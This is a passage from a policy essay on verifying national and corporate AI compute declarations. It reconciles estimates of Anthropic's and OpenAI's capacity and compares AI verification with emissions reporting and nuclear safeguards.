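3. **Errors in method.** Could wrong prices, chip types or power figures account for what is left?
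4. **A false declaration.** Is there still a gap that none of these can explain?

Definitions come first because differences in them can produce very large gaps, and the declaring company can often clear these up with a one-line answer. Lying comes last because a false accusation would be the most damaging mistake, and because the evidence for lying is mostly the failure of other explanations. The scientists who found the rise in CFC-11 emissions also tested the innocent explanations first.

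A dishonest company could keep supplying innocent explanations for the gap. Checkers can limit this by making the company state its definitions and dates before it sees the outside estimate. They should also ask how much of the gap each explanation covers. A company that blames timing for a twofold gap should be able to produce monthly figures that support that explanation.

### Anthropic's missing spending

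In April 2026, OpenAI sent its investors a memo comparing its computing capacity with Anthropic's. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI estimated Anthropic's 2025 capacity at 1.4 GW, or 74% of its own 1.9 GW. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, 42% as much as OpenAI did. At OpenAI's ratio of spending to power, $6.8 billion would have paid for about 0.8 GW.

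The 1.4 GW figure is OpenAI's estimate, not Anthropic's own declaration (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). OpenAI wanted to show that its rival was behind, so any bias probably made the figure too low, and correcting for that would widen the gap.

Epoch AI suggests four possible explanations:

| Explanation | What would test it | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
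| Anthropic's capacity grew mostly late in 2025 | Monthly cloud bills | Explains part of it |
| Anthropic's chips are cheaper | Contract prices for each type of chip | Could explain most of the rest |
| Anthropic's chips do less with each watt | A list of its chips by model | Explains very little |
| The power and spending figures use different accounting | The definitions behind each figure | Could close it or widen it |

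Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know how it arrived at 1.4 GW. If it counted facility power for Anthropic but only IT power for itself, an overhead factor of 1.2 would reduce Anthropic's share from 74% to 61%. A factor of 1.7, the top of Epoch AI's range, would reduce it to 43% and close the gap.

The treatment of models hosted by cloud companies may have the opposite effect. Anthropic pays for the compute when Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells access to its models, while OpenAI didn't pay for the compute Microsoft used to host OpenAI's models. Epoch AI estimates that this hosting used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Without it, Anthropic's spending would be about 38% of OpenAI's. That would widen the gap, unless OpenAI's 1.4 GW also includes the chips Microsoft used for hosting.

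Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing show that its 2025 spending on compute and infrastructure came late in the year. Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* gives the total as $7.33 billion, a little more than the press had reported. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025, which leaves about $5.0 billion for the second half, more than twice as much. Steady growth from the 2024 total would have made the second half only about 1.7 times the first.

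Anthropic's spending rate was higher still at the end of 2025. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, including $5.6 billion in the second quarter. It therefore spent about $3.3 billion in the first quarter, or $13 billion a year. In the second half of 2025 it spent at an average rate of $10 billion a year, so a reasonable guess for the rate on 31 December is $12 billion a year. That is about half of OpenAI's rate on the same date, compared with 42% for the whole year.

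Epoch AI converts Anthropic's 1.4 GW into 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. That is 68% of its estimate for OpenAI. Differences in chip efficiency explain little of the gap, because Anthropic's fleet provides an estimated 865 H100e per megawatt and OpenAI's about 890.

Anthropic apparently had 68% of OpenAI's computing capacity but spent about half as much on it. That works out to about $1.15 per H100e per hour for Anthropic and about $1.60 for OpenAI. The lower price seems plausible because Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia's chips, and Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that one recent TPU costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed. But that estimate is of the owner's cost, and Google doesn't rent out its chips at cost. If Anthropic's capacity was at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the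 two companies would have paid about the same price.

Prices can also differ a lot within one company. Anthropic's compute bill was $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion for short-term compute, which the company said "costs significantly more" than comparable compute on long contracts (Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*). If the short-term price was 50% higher, an analyst who applied the long-term price to the whole bill would overestimate Anthropic's capacity by 20%.

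None of this requires a false figure from anyone, but the gap won't close until somebody sees the contracts.

### What the Trainium2 campuses add

Two Amazon sites provide evidence that doesn't depend on OpenAI's memo. The Indiana campus had over 450,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and Anthropic was probably its only or main user. The Mississippi site had about 200,000 H100e. Epoch AI is less certain about who used that site, but thinks Anthropic was likely the only user. Allowing for that doubt, it estimates Anthropic's share of the two sites at 500,000 to 700,000 H100e.

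At Trainium2's efficiency, those chips would need between 0.66 and 0.93 GW. The spending comparison implied only 0.8 GW for everything Anthropic used, which would leave little or no power for the large numbers of Nvidia chips and TPUs it also rented. The evidence from the campuses suggests 0.8 GW is too low, but it isn't enough to confirm 1.4 GW, because nobody has counted those other chips.

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that "significant Trainium2 capacity" would start running that quarter. Counting those chips in the total for December 2025 would make the memo look more accurate than the evidence supports.

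Epoch AI's estimates of Anthropic's growth are also weakened by a change of method between years. The figure for the end of 2024, 209,000 H100e, comes from spending, while the figure for the end of 2025 starts from the memo. Together they imply 5.7-fold growth in a year. Using spending for both years, with the OpenAI estimate's $1.70 an hour for 2025, gives about 800,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and growth of just under fourfold. An emissions compiler would have recalculated the older figure when the method changed.

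### Where the inputs come from

| Input | Original source | Independent of the company whose capacity it measures? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 1.9 GW | OpenAI | No |
| OpenAI's cloud spending | Press reports about OpenAI's finances | Mostly not |
| Mix of Nvidia chips | Nvidia's sales | Yes |
| Rental prices | Market data | Yes, but OpenAI may have paid a different price |
| Anthropic's 1.4 GW | OpenAI | Yes, but from a rival and by an unknown method |
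| Anthropic's compute expense | Anthropic's filings | No |
| Trainium2 campuses | Satellite images and Amazon's statements | Largely |

The close match for OpenAI in 2025 therefore mostly shows that the company's accounts are consistent with its public statements, because the power and spending figures probably both came from OpenAI. Nvidia provided some outside evidence when it told investors that "one AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, had contributed a "meaningful amount" of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers, but it gave no number.

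Repetition can make a figure look better supported than it is. Futurism's *Bragging Rights* states Anthropic's 1.4 GW as fact, without mentioning that it was OpenAI's estimate. A reader who also found the number in Epoch AI's model might count two independent sources, though both took it from OpenAI.

Anthropic's securities filings are also self-declarations, although the company can face legal action for misleading investors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

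The best independent records are probably those of the companies that supply the computing. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Nearly all its capacity therefore appears in other companies' accounts. Microsoft could check much of OpenAI's spending, since it received close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*).

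Two company filings may already show one such match. SpaceX, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic, reported $5.03 billion of revenue from an unnamed "Customer B" in the third quarter of 2026. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, whose filing shows $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the same quarter. Neither filing names the other company in connection with these sums, so the match could be a coincidence, but a regulator with access to both companies' invoices could quickly check.

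## Where AI differs from emissions

Most of the figures behind the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic came from one of the two companies. Scientists, by contrast, can check reported HFC-23 emissions against measurements of the air, which factories can't falsify. Several other differences make AI harder to check than emissions, though a few make it easier.

### Nothing collects a trace of the work

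Measurements of the air include gas from factories nobody knew about, but when outsiders add up data centers, they include only the ones they have found. If they miss a site, their sum is too low, and they can't tell that from the sum itself. The evidence also disappears sooner. Scientists could measure CFC-11 years after its release, but a training run's pattern of power use stops when the run ends.

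*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that border officials can detect nuclear material because it is radioactive. A crate of AI chips, by contrast, gives off nothing that distinguishes it from other electronics.

AI's closest equivalent to a shared atmosphere is probably the chip supply chain, since a few factories make every advanced chip. Inspectors who counted chips there would get a total that included the chips in hidden data centers. Outsiders now have to estimate that total from company accounts, and their estimate for one Nvidia generation may be off by 15%. A count at the factory would be much more accurate, but unlike air sampling, it would need the consent of the manufacturers and their governments. It also wouldn't show what anyone did with the chips.

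### One hidden run can matter

Climate harm depends on total emissions. If a country that emits 400 million tonnes leaves 5% out of its report, the unreported 20 million tonnes do no more damage than any other 20 million.

A 5% error could matter far more in AI than in emissions. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had the equivalent of about 22 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and 5% of that is 1.1 million. Running in 16-bit at 40% utilisation, that many H100s could finish a 10^26-FLOP training run in less than three days.

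AI developers who want to cheat can also gain by splitting up their work. Dividing emissions among ten small power stations doesn't reduce a national total, but a developer that spreads a training run over ten cloud companies might stay below the reporting threshold at each. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this with splitting up bank transactions to avoid automatic reports.

It is an open question how large an error an agreement could tolerate. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* raises the question of how much secret work would defeat a slowdown, and whether it would take several training runs. The spending estimates for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai suggest a lot of secret work might be needed, because final runs accounted for only 10–23% of research compute spending. A government that hid just enough chips for one final run would still need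 compute for its experiments.

The same draft explains why imperfect checks might be good enough. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the harm from exposure, is greater than the expected gain. If exposure would do a government 20 times as much harm as the good it hoped to gain, any chance of detection above 5% should deter it. The chance of detection also grows with the number of acts a scheme requires. If a scheme takes 20 separate acts, each with a 10% chance of detection, the chance that at least one is detected is 88%.

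That calculation assumes the acts are independent, and they may not be. According to the draft, a government could practice on a secret copy of the monitoring equipment until it found a reliable trick, which might then work all 20 times. A cheat might also pass off a suspicious reading as a malfunction. But if the other side treated every malfunction as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, so the parties would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate them.

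### A fixed threshold loses its meaning

A tonne of carbon dioxide released in 2030 will cause about as much warming as a tonne released in 1990, so a target in tonnes means much the same from one decade to the next. A fixed limit on compute allows more capable systems over time, because developers keep getting more out of the same amount.

The best measurements of this are for the cost of running models. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could match that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, and less than fivefold a year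 two years later.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the annual fall at fivefold to tenfold, and Zhu's quality-adjusted prices fell by about half. The rate depends on what one measures.

None of these figures applies directly to training. Some of the fall in price comes from cheaper chips, and Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge extra while a level of performance is new. If we assume, more cautiously, that the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, below both the American and the EU thresholds. About 3,700 H100s could train it in a month, and a site that size is too small to find reliably from satellite images.

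Training that needs less compute would therefore weaken both the threshold and the search for hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this search is the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. They expect monitoring of known sites and tracking of new chips to hold up better, because inspectors can follow each chip.

A fixed threshold also covers a growing number of ordinary models. Epoch AI has estimated that the training compute of leading language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020, so a training run that was exceptional when lawmakers set the threshold may soon be routine.

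A regulator can deal with this by revising its threshold every few months, as Casper and colleagues propose. Rival governments would find this harder because they would have to negotiate each change. They might do better to agree at the start that the threshold falls every year unless both sides decide otherwise. But each reduction would add more developers and smaller sites to check, which would cost more.

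### How far an old report understates the present

The computing capacity that companies add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the total stock grows at the same rate, then:

Present capacity ÷ reported capacity = 2^(age of the figure in months ÷ 9)

For a figure 15 months old, this gives 2^(15/9) ≈ 3.2. The table uses the ages that emissions figures reach under the current timetable. Its last column uses a faster rate, because Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

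| Age of the newest figure | When emissions figures are this old | Present ÷ reported, doubling every 9 months | Present ÷ reported, tripling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months | Annual inventory, at filing | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 24 months | Biennial report, at filing | 6.3 | 9 |
| 27 months | Annual inventory, just before the next | 8 | 12 |
| 48 months | Biennial report, just before the next | 40 | 81 |

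A government that kept to the Paris timetable could honestly declare 100,000 H100e on a day when it had 630,000. By contrast, Britain's emissions fell by 51% in 33 years, or about 2% a year, so a two-year-old figure is typically off by only about 4%.

Growth may be faster or slower in individual countries than worldwide, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, though they aren't statistically significant. But growth would have to slow enormously before the emissions timetable made sense for AI.

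An old figure also makes a lie harder to detect. If a government declares its capacity as of two years ago and outsiders estimate five times as much today, growth alone could explain the gap. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that rate it would grow about 11-fold in two years. New sites can also appear between reports.

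This problem is fairly easy to fix. If operators declared their chips a month after each quarter ended, the newest figure would always be between one and four months old. Present capacity would be 8–36% above the declared figure, a gap no bigger than the usual error in outside estimates. Large companies already publish their accounts about this quickly. Operators would need to give notice of training runs in advance, because even a quarterly report could arrive after a run had finished.

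### Secrets and the motive to cheat

Governments publish fuel statistics for their own reasons, and a rival gains little by reading them. But a rival that obtains a model's weights, the numbers set during training, gets the model without paying to train it. Code and military uses are just as sensitive.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can weaken a country's security. An inspector could also be a spy, so *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* plans for inspectors who try to steal model weights as well as operators who try to cheat.

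Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that leading American and Chinese companies already understand industry-wide technical figures, so sharing them is unlikely to change the balance between the two countries. That seems right for general trends, but not for the location of a military computing cluster. Governments could send sensitive entries confidentially to an international body, as they do with nuclear declarations, but they would probably still want to leave out military AI. Leaving military fuel out of an emissions total omits perhaps 5.5% of emissions, whereas the military entries might be the most important ones for AI.

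The motive to cheat is also stronger with AI, since hiding emissions only saves the cost of cutting them, while a secret training run might bring a lasting advantage. Each side must also worry that the other is already cheating. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes US Vice President Vance saying he didn't know whether to pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too.

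Gan's model shows how this fear could undo an agreement over time. A leading country and a follower six months behind agree to pause, but both keep adding chips. The longer the pause lasts, the faster either could advance if it secretly started again. The time the follower would need to catch up with the halted leader falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. The leader would have less time to notice and respond, so deterring the follower would take more monitoring, until the burden of monitoring outweighed the agreement's benefits.

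In Gan's main example this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. If both countries also carry out verified safety research, the agreement lasts about 25 months. All of these are much shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project plan that Gan examines.

The months depend on an invented scenario and on assumptions about what each government values, so they aren't forecasts. The model also leaves out the security cost of letting inspectors in. But it gives good reason to think that checks strong enough when a pause begins may be too weak two years later. Governments could slow this weakening by limiting new chips as well as training. Gan also argues that a lower risk of catastrophe would benefit both countries, which gives them a reason to pay for monitoring.

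### What is easier in AI

Emissions come from huge numbers of cars, cattle, boilers and fields, while advanced AI chips depend on TSMC and very few other companies. Three firms make the fast memory the chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt production of new chips as a last resort, which would be much easier than stopping the world's coal mines.

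Ownership has also become more concentrated. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The Paris Agreement needed nearly 200 parties, whereas an AI agreement could start with the United States and China, which have received about 82% of new capacity since 2022. But the 29% of capacity that the five companies don't hold is more than 6 million H100e, so inspecting only those companies would leave a lot of capacity where work could be hidden.

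Inspectors can also recount chips by serial number, or have them switched off and check that they stay off. The largest stocks of chips are in buildings visible in satellite images.

These advantages apply mainly to work that needs many advanced chips. They will matter less if dangerous work comes to need fewer of those chips, or if Huawei's separate supply chain grows.

### The nuclear alternative

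Many people who want stricter checks on AI look to nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, uses them to check that countries don't divert material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how a facility's operator lists all its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location. The agency compares the list with what its inspectors find, and with open sources and information from other governments.

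*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that the material is monitored with seals and cameras, and that the agency can begin a special inspection if routine ones don't provide enough information. Reviewers under the Paris Agreement can only ask more questions.

| | Paris Agreement | Nuclear safeguards | A strict AI scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts | The country | The operator, then inspectors | The operator, then inspectors |
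| Between reports | Outsiders may sample the air | Seals and cameras | Cameras, guards and network taps |
| If the information is inadequate | Questions and recommendations | Special inspection | Inspection at short notice |
| Physical trace | Gases in the shared air | Radiation | Heat and electricity use, mostly at the site |

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues for inspectors who work inside laboratories and data centers, as they do at nuclear plants and banks. They could question employees and examine the equipment by hand. Scher and Thiergart write that most of the technical methods they studied need years of development, but that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

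Supporters of strict checks disagree about what to verify. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes certifying a model's total training FLOP, its size and general design, whether it has been safety-tested, and any declared limits on its use. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that such totals will be inadequate for verification between rivals. A permitted model and a banned one could take the same number of FLOP to train. A total also can't show whether someone used an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign.

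The draft would instead apply the hashed records and random checks described earlier to every run of every model. Its designer wants the equipment to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of what the chips it monitors cost.

The objection to totals seems right for any rule about which models may run or what people may do with them, but it is weaker for a simple limit on the size of training runs. Even the stricter scheme needs totals to reveal work missing from the records, because random samples can't detect it.

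The nuclear model also has weaknesses. The system took decades to build, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that it still has significant gaps. The full safeguards apply mainly to countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. The United States and China, which an AI agreement would most need to bind, accept inspections only at facilities they choose to offer.

Arms control between nuclear powers may therefore be a closer precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could distinguish missile types by measuring the neutrons they emitted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says AI has no comparable method. Researchers can't yet examine a model's internals and reach a conclusion about its dangers that all experts would accept.

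### Starting with reports

Governments can use different verification models for different purposes. Krawec judged how feasible AI versions of 24 IAEA tools would be. Of the three that Krawec discusses in detail, the most feasible is a public database of news, research papers, company statements and shipping records, which independent researchers could build without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports by developers come next, and compulsory lists of hardware come last because no international body has the power to demand them.

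Those ratings measure how easily countries could start using each tool, and a database of news reports wouldn't catch a careful government. But the two easiest tools closely resemble emissions reporting and the outside estimates that accompany it, so they are realistic first steps. The IAEA's voluntary scheme also lets countries report monthly or quarterly, which would suit AI better than the Paris timetable.

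Early reports would make later inspections easier. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that someone can check. Routine reporting would require governments to do some of this work, such as deciding what counts as a chip or a site, before a crisis led each of them to push for definitions that favored it.

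It would also create a record from before any limit existed. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to come under control through declarations when an agreement begins. A government that had reported 2 million chips in earlier years would then struggle to declare only 1.5 million without explaining where the rest went. A government that expected limits could understate its chips from the beginning, but its own companies would be boasting to investors about their computing power at the same time.

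The main danger of starting with reports is that governments might stop there. In emissions reporting, 32 years passed between the 1992 treaty and the deadline for the first reports under rules that covered nearly all countries. AI is changing too fast for governments to wait that long. They would have to fund work on inspection methods and secure monitoring equipment while the first reports were coming in, and could agree in advance on a date for the first trial inspections.
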